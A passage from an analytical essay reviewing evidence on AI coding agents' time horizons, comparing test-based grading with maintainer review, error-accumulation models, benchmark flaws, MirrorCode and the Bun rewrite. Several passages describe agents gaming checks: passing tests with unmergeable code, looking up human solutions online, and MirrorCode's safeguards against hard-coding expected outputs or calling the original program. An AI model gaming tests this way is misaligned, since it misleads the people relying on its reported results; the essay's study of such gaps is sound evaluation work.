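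More tasks of the same kind wouldn't solve this. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) uses a dataset of 51,000 tasks to relate agents' success to properties of the required patch, the repository and the issue description. A sample that large can reveal small effects. But the dataset consists of executable tasks that developers built for training agents, so it leaves out work that is hard to check.

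### Missing context

Several rival explanations for agents' failures don't involve messiness. One is that agents lack context, the knowledge about a project that an experienced employee has but the instructions leave out. For example, a maintainer may remember a similar bug or know that the team prefers a quick patch to a rewrite.

The best evidence comes from METR's test on its own code. Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues from an internal repository, split one of them in two, and gave them all to GPT-4o, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1. This was real work that staff needed done, and the models couldn't have seen the solutions in training. Maintainers graded each attempt as they would a pull request. An attempt scored 1 if they could merge it as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed small changes first, and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite.

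The researchers also timed outside contractors on four of the six pieces of work:

| Work | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Average score: GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1, an error about a missing file | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Issue 8, a change to a statistical method | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue 9, second half | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 0 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
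| Issue 11, comments in ten Python files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Three of these jobs took a maintainer five minutes, yet o1's average score on them ranged from 0 to 0.88. The commenting task was the simplest for maintainers, and the models failed it in all 30 runs. With its 39-minute horizon, o1 should succeed about 86% of the time on a five-minute task but only 32% of the time on a 93-minute one. Using the contractor's time instead of the maintainer's therefore makes the failures much less surprising. It doesn't fully explain them, since o1 scored zero in all eight of its runs, but one task is weak evidence.

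Contractors and models struggled for different reasons. The contractors often didn't know the tools and had to find out, for example, what DVC was (a program for tracking data and experiments). The models knew the tools and techniques but had trouble with the larger context of a working code base. This suggests that a contractor's time predicts a model's success well only by coincidence, and it may stop doing so for newer models that are better at reading large code bases.

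The study is small and the models are old. It also can't separate missing context from strict grading, because the maintainers may have rejected work for breaking conventions that the issue didn't mention. Missing context probably doesn't explain much of METR's messiness result, because METR designs its tasks to need little context and times people who also lack that context. Missing context better explains why agents might disappoint an employer who expects them to match experienced staff.

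### Training data and new ideas

Agents may also do well on tidy tasks because they were trained on similar ones. If developers have trained models mostly on tasks that a program can grade, success will correlate with tidiness even if messiness itself is no obstacle.

Part of METR's suite is close to what AI companies train for. *How to game the METR plot* looks at HCAST tasks that take people between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, of which METR's original set had only 14. Most HCAST tasks of that length are cybersecurity exercises or machine-learning engineering. The HCAST paper describes each one, so a company could commission similar tasks and train on them, and OpenAI has said that it targets these skills. Such training could raise a model's time horizon without making it better at other work of the same length, though this evidence doesn't show how large the effect is.

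The reanalysis found no clear effect of closeness to training data, but its measure was GPT-5.4's guess about what companies train on. A developer could run a much better test by training one copy of a model on tidy tasks and another on messy tasks of the same length and subject, then comparing them on new messy tasks. If lack of practice is the main cause of the messiness penalty, most of the penalty should disappear in the second copy.

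Another possibility is that agents struggle to come up with new approaches. The one factor that passed in the reanalysis, "only known approaches", fits this. But a task that an agent can solve with known approaches is also likely to resemble its training data, so the result supports both explanations about equally. The author's best guess, which combines the two, is that agents do best on tasks close to their training and on tasks where they can keep making small changes that raise a score. The second kind of task requires feedback, because the agent needs a way to measure its score.

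*5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, by another co-author of METR's time-horizon paper, gives more weight to judgement. A one-minute programming task might be a ten-line function with an obvious right answer, while an eight-hour task requires design decisions that are harder to score. The author thinks models have worse taste than people who are equally good at carrying out the work. A lack of specialist knowledge seems to the author a less likely explanation for METR's results, since models seem to know the relevant fields well. These are impressions from someone who worked on the measurements, and the author calls for experiments to tell the explanations apart.

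### Perception

Differences between domains show that a task can be tidy and still very hard for an agent. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons from published results on nine benchmarks. As of March 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, science questions and mathematics contests. In visual computer use, where the agent operates a desktop or a website, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. These tasks have definite goals and automatic grading, so unclear success criteria can't explain the shorter horizons.

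Poor perception may explain some agent failures. The paper introducing OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents work from screenshots, attributes 75% of the failures examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. But time horizons were also short on WebArena, where agents can read a web page's underlying structure as text, and METR notes that clicking errors might not explain those failures.

The size of the gap is uncertain. For OSWorld, METR had only overall scores, so it assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as on its own suite, and it used the length of recorded demonstrations as the human times. The figures are also well over a year old. METR gave a more recent example in its January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, where it put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

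### Errors that accumulate

An agent might also fail simply because a longer task gives it more chances to make a mistake. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a very simple model of this kind fits METR's original data about as well as METR's own curve. It assumes that the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured in human time:

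p = 2^(−t/h)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, which works like a radioactive half-life. An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on a one-hour task and a quarter of the time on a two-hour task. On a four-hour task it succeeds about 6% of the time, compared with 23% on METR's curve in the earlier example.

This is what we would expect if tasks consisted of many steps and the agent had to get every one right, with no chance to recover from mistakes. Under those assumptions, the 80% horizon would be about a third as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. Length also matters much less when it doesn't add steps. On one video benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes.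 METR suspects that the drop is small because a question about a long video doesn't take many more steps to answer.

But chance mistakes can't fully explain the failures. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success in every run on tasks near its horizon, it would succeed in all six runs on about one task in 64. It did so on about a third of them. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks* also reports that agents' failure rate falls as a task goes on, whereas under the simple model it would stay constant.

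Differences between tasks could explain both observations. Ord notes that some tasks may carry a higher risk per minute than others. Suppose an agent's half-life is 15 minutes on half of the tasks and four hours on the rest. If the tasks take an hour, it will succeed on about 6% of the first kind and 84% of the second, or 45% overall. If they take two hours, the overall rate is about 36%, whereas a single constant risk would have cut it to 20%. The risk per minute seems to fall as tasks get longer because the tasks that the agent still completes are mostly the less risky ones.

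Accumulating errors alone can't explain METR's messiness result, because excess success already accounts for task length. But messiness could be one of the things that raise the risk per minute. For example, an agent that can't check its work will carry forward mistakes it might otherwise have corrected. Messiness and accumulating errors would then be parts of the same explanation. Ord found that people's success fell more slowly with task length than the constant-risk model predicts, which hints that people recover from mistakes better than agents do. But the slower decline could also come from averaging over people of different skill levels.

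Hard tasks lead to both long runs and failures, so it is hard to tell from ordinary data whether long runs cause failures. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) addresses this problem by using 9,374 runs in which 19 agents attempted the same 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Comparing successful and failed runs on the same task keeps the difficulty constant.

A more direct approach is to remove earlier mistakes and see whether later work improves. *SWE-Cycle* (2026) splits the work of resolving a software issue into three separate tasks and gives agents the correct inputs for each, so an error in one can't affect the next. When agents did the whole job themselves, no model completed more than 14% of issues by the paper's strict measure. That figure doesn't prove that early mistakes harmed later work, because an agent that passed each of three independent stages half the time would pass all three only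 12.5% of the time. The researchers also found signs that agents gain useful context from doing the connected stages, which would partly offset the harm from their earlier mistakes.

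## How much lower do agents score when people judge the work instead of tests?

In METR's largest comparison, agents scored about 24 percentage points lower when software maintainers judged their code than when automatic tests did. Both methods graded the same code, so the difference can't come from the length of the tasks, their subject or how much the models had practised on similar ones. Those factors make comparisons between messy and tidy tasks hard to interpret.

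### The productivity puzzle

METR began comparing the two kinds of grading because two of its own results seemed to conflict. It had measured a time horizon of about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But in a trial from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools (95% interval: 2 to 39%). The developers brought 246 tasks from their own projects, many of them about an hour long, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. An agent that could do half of such tasks alone should have saved the developers time.

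The slowdown has probably disappeared since then. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial that began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Another 47 developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50% said they had held back tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI helps most, so the real speedup is likely to be larger. In METR's May 2026 survey, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March, but METR questions the size of that figure, and its own staff gave the lowest estimates of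 any group.

### The August 2025 study

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) tested one explanation for the original slowdown, that agents might write code that passes tests but that nobody could use without changes. It used 18 issues from the first trial. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. Maintainers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each issue, and 1.3 hours on average.

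An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues without seeing the original programmers' tests. The researchers threw out runs in which the agent had found the human solution online. It passed all the hidden tests in 38% of the remaining runs, give or take 19 points. That is close to the 44% that METR's curve predicts for 1.3-hour tasks, given a one-hour horizon and the slope from the earlier worked example.

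The researchers then chose one run at random for each issue and had time to review 15 of the resulting pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared code base that a maintainer either merges (accepts) or sends back. None of the 15 was good enough to merge without substantial extra work. Only four had passed the tests, so the success rate on the work METR graded both ways fell from 27% to zero, rather than from 38%.

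| Problem | Failed the tests (11 runs) | Passed the tests (4 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| The main function is missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Major parts have no adequate tests | 10 | 4 |
| Documentation is missing or below the project's standard | 8 of 9 | 3 |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other code quality problems, such as brittle or verbose code | 7 | 2 |

Every pull request had at least three of these problems, and three pull requests had all five. Runs that passed the tests had roughly the same problems as runs that failed, except for the first problem, which the tests should catch.

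For one issue, the agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting an emoji in half. Its version passed all 26 test cases and did the same thing as the human version. But the code was longer than necessary, repeated unnecessary checks and didn't use an existing function that would have done part of the work. It also lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix it.

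Some of these problems might be easy to prevent. METR told the agent to test its solution and run any style checks, but didn't ask for documentation. The agent also had only basic tools. Both projects are large and mature, with stricter standards than many programmers have to meet.

### Repair times and the limits of 15 reviews

The researchers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make each pull request mergeable. For the four that passed the tests, they estimated 26 minutes, about a third of the 1.3 hours that maintainers had spent on an average issue. This implies an average of about 48 minutes for the other 11. METR calls these estimates very rough. The people who made them weren't the original programmers and worked by comparing the agent's code with the human solution.

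The study makes it less surprising that AI slowed developers down, but the repair times, taken literally, don't explain the slowdown. A developer who spends 42 minutes on repairs instead of 78 minutes on the whole job still saves 36 minutes. Writing instructions, waiting for the agent and reading its code could use up that time, but METR didn't measure this.

The result of zero mergeable pull requests out of 15 is also compatible with a true rate as high as about 18%, the one-sided 95% upper bound. If the true rate is q, the chance of finding none in 15 independent reviews is (1 − q)^15, which falls to 5% when q is about 18%. The reviews weren't fully independent, since most of the issues came from one project, and this also weakens the evidence.

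The estimate is even less precise for code that passes tests. There were only four such pull requests, none of them mergeable, so the same calculation gives an upper bound of 53% on the mergeable share. If half of the agent's test-passing work were mergeable, METR would still have had a 6% chance of finding no mergeable example among the four.

### The March 2026 study

In March 2026 METR published a much larger comparison, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. Four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified (two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 pull requests that agents had written for 95 issues. METR took the pull requests from existing runs by the research group Epoch AI, which used five models ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

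Of the 296, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. METR assumed that maintainers would also reject anything that failed the tests, and used the 31 failures to check this.

The maintainers reviewed the code on GitHub, much as they normally would, and either accepted it or requested changes. METR made two exceptions. It told them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any. In August, inadequate tests had been a problem in 14 of the 15 pull requests, so this exception probably made a large difference. METR also couldn't run continuous integration, the automatic tests and style checks that projects normally apply to every proposed change. Instead, it told the maintainers that the code had passed an automatic grader.

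Unlike in August, METR didn't tell the reviewers whether a person or an AI had written each pull request. Other research suggests that knowing this can affect how people judge the work. In the survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 79.5% of respondents said they would be likely to accept new tests from a human without asking for an explanation, as long as the automatic checks passed, compared with 61.5% for AI-written tests. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) describes maintainers who closed pull requests with no explanation except that they looked AI-generated. Without blinding, such attitudes could account for some of the gap between test results and human judgments.

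The blinding was imperfect because AI code often has a recognisable style, and maintainers may have remembered human changes that were already part of their project. They also saw up to six solutions to the same issue, which might have made them stricter or more lenient over time, but METR found no sign of this.

### Adjusting for rejected human code

Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with their own earlier decisions. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human solutions that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. On average, they rated these solutions as 90% of the way to mergeable, so most of the rejections were probably over minor fixes.

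METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's attempts, its adjusted score is 34/68 = 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because every human solution passes the tests.

Without the adjustment, the average gap between tests and maintainers is 34.9 percentage points. With it, the gap is 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Let A be the share of attempts that pass the tests and M the share that maintainers accept. We can then work out the averages behind the two gaps:

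A − M = 34.9

A − M/0.68 = 24.2

Solving these shows that, on average, the agents passed the tests on about 58% of issues (A) and maintainers accepted their code on about 23% (M), or 33% after the adjustment. Among pull requests that passed the tests, maintainers accepted about 39%, or 58% after the adjustment. METR summarises this by saying that roughly half of test-passing pull requests are unfit to merge.

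These figures fit the August result. If maintainers accept 39% of test-passing work, there is about a 14% chance that they would accept none of four pull requests. The human solutions were also far larger in August, averaging more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in March.

Dividing by the 68% acceptance rate for human solutions adds uncertainty that METR's standard error doesn't include. That rate comes from only 47 solutions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers reject good AI code as often as good human code. If they accepted some human solutions because they recognised them, the 68% is too high and the real gap is smaller.

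The gap also varied between projects:

| Project | Maintainers | Adjusted gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 2 | 18.3 points | 4.6 |
| Sphinx | 1 | 23.3 points | 4.1 |
| pytest | 1 | 43.1 points | 5.2 |

Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest work, so we can't tell whether the project or the reviewer has unusually high standards. All three gaps are well above zero, but four other maintainers could easily produce a different average.

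### Why maintainers rejected the code

The maintainers attributed each rejection mainly to poor code quality, damage to other parts of the project, or failure to fix the issue properly. Many rejections were for quality problems, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions, but some of the code that passed the tests didn't work. So part of the gap comes from bugs that better tests could catch, and part from qualities that tests can't easily measure.

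The mix of failures varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional failures in the code that passed. Maintainers accepted little more code from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though more of Opus 4's failures were only about quality. GPT-5 was substantially worse at code quality than the Anthropic models.

The gap was still large when work didn't have to be fully mergeable to count as a success. When METR counted every attempt that passed the tests and that the maintainer rated at least 80% of the way to mergeable, the unadjusted gap shrank from 34.9 points to 23.8.

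Small differences in success rates can become large differences in time horizons. METR estimated each model's horizon twice, using the benchmark's own estimates of how long the issues take people:

| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
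| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

This happens because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. With the slope from the earlier worked example, if an agent's success rate on tasks near its horizon dropped from 50% to 25%, its horizon would shrink by a factor of about 3.6. The horizons in the table are less reliable than the scores. Most of the issues take people a similar amount of time, so METR had to extend the curves beyond the data. It also seems to have used the maintainers' decisions without adjusting for the human solutions.

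### What a change of grader can show

The finished pull requests stay the same and only the grader changes, so the gap measures how far a test score overstates the share of work that a maintainer would accept. It doesn't show whether agents do worse on tasks that are hard to check, because METR didn't change the tasks. It also doesn't measure how much feedback during a run helps. An agent that could see a maintainer's comments might fix most of the problems on its second attempt.

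Each agent had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer, which METR lists as one of the study's main limits. Human programmers usually revise their work. According to Greptile (2026), a company that sells code-review software, human pull requests go through an average of 2.2 review cycles before someone merges them. For changes of 10 to 49 lines by any author, the average is 1.5. The human solutions in METR's baseline had already been through this process, so METR was comparing agents' first drafts with finished human work.

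For this reason METR doesn't claim that agents can't write mergeable code. Better prompts and tools might remove many of the quality problems. The study is also limited to one benchmark, old issues and models released no later than September 2025. Its evidence on whether the gap is growing is much weaker than its evidence for the gap itself.

### Flaws in SWE-bench Verified

The tests are sometimes a poor standard. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%), which is at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

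In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution, such as using a function name that the issue never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the issue didn't specify. For example, one issue describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning models had seen the problems or their solutions in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce original fixes or exact details of some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter the issue didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes.

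Contamination probably affects METR's gap less than it affects the scores. A model that has memorized the original fix will tend to do well on both the tests and maintainer review, since maintainers once merged that fix. The gap could grow slightly if the model has memorized only a detail that the tests require.

Overly strict tests are a bigger problem for METR's estimate, because METR counted nearly all code that failed the tests as unacceptable. Maintainers reviewed 31 pull requests that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one issue. Correcting for this barely changes the result, but the 31 weren't a random sample. About 42% of attempts failed the tests, so if maintainers would have accepted one in five of those, the adjusted gap would shrink by about 12 points, or half. One in five is only an illustration, but it is hard to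 rule out given OpenAI's audit.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew that advice after a similar audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have tests so weak that incomplete solutions pass. For 9.4% of all tasks, weak tests were the problem human reviewers chose most often. Such tests would make agents look better than they are, as happened where METR's maintainers found functional failures.

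### Evidence from 2026 models

METR doesn't seem to have repeated the maintainer study with newer models. METR's *Notes*, which lists its smaller studies up to November 2026, includes no follow-up.

The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark introduced in June 2026 by Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks for their own projects and specified what they would require before merging a solution (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A solution that fails any essential requirement scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the remaining criteria it meets. Programs check some of the criteria, and language models judge others, such as readability.

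Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at launch, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. In one task, the agent had to send every warning in a program through a new function. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a multi-line warning and printed the rest the old way. The output was the same, but a later change to the function would have affected only the first line, so the solution failed.

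Quality was therefore still a problem for a leading model in mid-2026. But the scores combine functional tests with the other criteria and come from deliberately hard tasks, so we can't use them to tell whether METR's 24-point gap has changed. Cognition has since revised the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a version that gives zero to agents that look up solutions online, and Cognition's leaderboard now uses version 2.0.

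Real projects merge AI code more often than METR's maintainers did. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), projects had merged 73.5% of the agent pull requests examined, including many that introduced new code-quality warnings. However, these pull requests restructured existing code rather than resolving a fixed set of issues. Code can also be merged without anyone checking it. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) that most AI-written pull requests on GitHub received no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing for the rest.

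Later repairs give a better idea of whether merged code was finished. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by five coding agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The odds that the code later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' work as for people's. When agents' code needed a fix, the same agent wrote it about 70% of the time.

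## How large a task can agents finish when checking is cheap?

Agents can finish some software projects that would take a person weeks, and perhaps months, if they can easily check their work as they go. The agents in METR's maintainer study submitted first drafts and never learned what was wrong with them. On a project with a good test suite, an agent can run the tests, fix what fails and repeat, hundreds of times if necessary. In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argued that this kind of feedback makes a much larger difference than most measurements suggest.

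### The factor of 20

Greenblatt's argument is about ESNI tasks, which are software tasks that an agent can verify easily and cheaply and that need few new ideas. An idea counts as new if it isn't already on the internet. Writing a faster replacement for an existing program is usually an ESNI task, but inventing a better way to train language models usually isn't, because it takes good ideas and expensive experiments.

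Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that agents' 50% time horizon was about 20 times longer on ESNI tasks than on METR's suite, and calls a factor well above 100 plausible. Greenblatt had expected a factor of about 4. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, so a factor of 4 would give 48 hours, or just over one work week, and a factor of 20 would give 240 hours, or six work weeks.

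An agent with a 12-hour horizon should complete far fewer than half of six-week tasks, which are 20 times as long as its horizon. With the slope from the earlier worked example, METR's curve predicts success on about 7% of them. Ord's model, in which the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, predicts a success rate of 2^(−20), or about one in a million.

But most of the numbers in Greenblatt's comparison are personal estimates:

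| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's suite | METR's measurement, with a wide interval |
| The best public models have a horizon between a month and several years on ESNI tasks | Greenblatt's estimate, from personal trials and other people's demonstrations |
| The ratio is about 20 | Greenblatt's estimate |
| The ratio should have been about 4 | Greenblatt's earlier expectation |
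| Horizons on randomly chosen work inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's suite | Greenblatt's estimate |

For the trials, Greenblatt wrote software that coordinates several agents and gave it two large programming projects. Greenblatt estimates that the agents did three to 12 months of useful work on them. In one project, the agents matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects, though their version had bugs and lacked some features. The program they wrote in the other project was impressive but probably worse than the best open-source program of its kind. Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing guidance and sometimes had to remind the agents to keep going or to clean up their code.

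Greenblatt didn't name the projects, so nobody else can check the estimates. Nobody timed a person on the same work, and two projects are far too few to estimate the task size at which agents succeed 50% of the time.

In a third trial with the same software, the agents had to improve a piece of AI research that people had already optimised heavily. They made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They spent most of their time on small adjustments, and were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. When Greenblatt tried to automate AI safety research, poor judgment was the main obstacle. The contrast between the third trial and the earlier ones is more informative than the factor of 20, because the same person made the estimates and the same software coordinated the agents. However, people also find it hard to improve something already well optimised.

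METR reached a similar but more cautious conclusion from broader evidence, including information from AI companies about how they use agents internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), when progress is easy to verify, agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, such as rewriting existing programs, finding security flaws and making code faster. Agents did much worse at work that required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an opponent. The reanalysis described earlier found no clear advantage for ESNI tasks within METR's task suite, so the evidence for a large effect comes from outside the suite.

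### How testing corrects bad judgment

Greenblatt's explanation for the long horizons is that agents can work in a loop:

1. The agent turns the instructions into a set of tests, or a benchmark that produces a score.
2. It writes a first version of the program and runs the tests.
3. It picks a failure and works out the cause from the error message or the wrong output.
4. It changes the code and runs all the tests again, in case the repair broke something else.
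5. It keeps the change if the results improved, then moves on to the next failure. From time to time it adds tests for cases it had missed.

A bad decision in this loop wastes time but rarely ruins the project. Suppose a program has 200 parts and an agent gets each part right 95% of the time. Without checking, its chance of getting them all right is 0.95^200, or about one in 29,000. If its tests catch 90% of the faults and it eventually repairs every fault they catch, each part has a 0.5% chance of staying wrong, and the agent gets the whole program right 37% of the time (0.995^200). If the tests catch 99% of the faults, it succeeds 90% of the time.

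The agent writes equally good code in all three cases, so the whole improvement comes from the tests. Ord's model can fail so badly here because it assumes that mistakes are final, whereas an agent with good tests can usually undo them.

The loop depends on the quality of the tests. An agent that misunderstands the instructions may write tests that reflect the same misunderstanding, then produce a program that passes them all. Greenblatt suggests having several agents write tests separately, or having agents improve the tests during the project. Even then, the loop doesn't improve qualities that no test covers. The code in Greenblatt's two projects was of low quality, much like the test-passing code that METR's maintainers rejected.

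The project also has to be one that an agent can improve a little at a time. Greenblatt thinks it is much harder to build programs this way if they run on many machines at once or depend on difficult algorithms. In such programs, a single failed test may reveal that the overall design is wrong, which no small repair can fix.

If an agent can notice and fix nearly all its mistakes, the length of a task shouldn't matter much. For this reason, Greenblatt predicted that horizons on fairly difficult ESNI tasks would reach years or even decades by the end of 2026, but that the 90% horizon would be only hours or days. If both predictions are right, agents would finish some enormous projects and fail some that take a person a week, so an employer couldn't tell whether an agent could do a task just from knowing that it is ESNI.

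### Help in training and help during the run

Greenblatt argues that when work is easy to check, developers can use test results as a training reward and to compare training methods, and the agent can use tests to find its own mistakes during a run.

The same test suite can be used to train an agent and to give it feedback during a run, so we can't tell from the agent's success rate alone which use helped. Training also teaches models how to use tests, so the benefit of feedback during a run may depend on that training.

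An experiment could separate how much tests help during a run from how much they help in training. Researchers would give the same model the same task twice, once with working tests and once without, and grade both results with hidden tests. The result would apply only to that model, though, since a model that had always trained with tests might perform unusually badly without them.

The distinction affects how developers could improve agents on tasks they do poorly. If agents mainly lack practice, a developer could pay experts to grade work on those tasks and train on the grades. If they mainly lack feedback while working, training might help less, and the agents would need some new way to check their work.

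### MirrorCode

The best measurements of how agents perform on large, checkable tasks come from MirrorCode, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR. An agent must rewrite an entire program without seeing the source code. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes 25 target programs, including file utilities, compression tools, bioinformatics software and programming language interpreters.

The agent gets the original program's documentation and some example tests. It can also run the program on any input and see the output, which answers almost any question about correct behaviour. It can use a special tool to run its own code on the visible tests as often as it likes. Epoch AI points out that the agent has no source code to translate piece by piece, so it must devise a structure for the whole program.

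Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and the agent never sees about a third of them. Without hidden tests, the agent could write a table of the expected outputs instead of a working program. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the new program produces exactly the right output on every test. It also scores the code on a separate machine that doesn't contain the original program, so the agent can't submit code that just runs the original. Epoch AI tested these protections by telling an agent to cheat, and the agent failed.

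Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote gotree, a toolkit for analysing evolutionary trees with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI estimates that a person without AI would need two to 17 weeks to do this. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. The best rewrites passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests but failed on an unusual case in one rarely used command, so they don't count as solved under the strict rule.

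Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, 56%, when the benchmark launched in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The technology news site The Decoder reports that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Agents reliably solved the small programs but none of the largest ones, even with far more computing time than most benchmarks allow. One run on a large task lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI's current leaderboard leaves out the small programs and uses different limits, so its scores aren't comparable with the 56%.

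Gotree looks consistent with Greenblatt's factor of 20 but can't confirm it. Two to 17 weeks is 80 to 680 working hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model from that spring, at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Dividing the gotree range by 16 hours gives a ratio between 5 and 43. Using the ends of METR's interval widens that to between 1.5 and 80. Gotree is also a single prominent success, whereas a horizon is the task length at which an agent fails half the time.

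The human times in this comparison are mostly estimated rather than measured. Epoch AI estimated how long gotree would take a person, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in its suite that take eight hours or more.

METR has suggested two possible reasons why agents perform better on MirrorCode than on METR's main suite. The tasks come with a precise specification that agents can check their work against, and AI companies may already train models on similar tasks. METR left open whether one or both are true, and we can't tell from the published results because every agent had the same tests and the same access to the original program. To test the effect of checking, Epoch AI would have to withhold both, since agents without the tests could still compare their output with the original's.

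Memorization is another possible explanation, since the target programs are open source and models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI checked for this and found that agents succeeded on several programs they didn't seem to have memorized, and failed on some they did seem to have memorized. It concludes that memorization probably doesn't account for most of the results, though it may have helped.

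The large budgets could matter too, since many coding benchmarks stop an agent after it has spent between $1 and $10. Greenblatt thinks better software around the models would moderately improve their results on METR's suite, but that most of the gap comes from the kind of task. METR tried two AI companies' own coding tools on its suite and found no significant improvement, which gives his view some support.

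### The Bun rewrite

Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to rewrite it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The agents produced a version that passed all of Bun's tests in 11 days, at a list price of about $165,000. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

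The project was close to an ideal ESNI task. The old program, about 535,000 lines long, was a complete description of what the new one should do, and Sumner told the agents to keep its structure. The tests were written in a third language, so they worked on both versions. On Linux, there were more than 60,000 tests, which made about 1.4 million checks.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, and had Claude write a guide. Agents tried the guide on three files before translating all 1,448. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code and at least two others looked for mistakes, seeing only the changes and not the first agent's reasoning. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took about two days.

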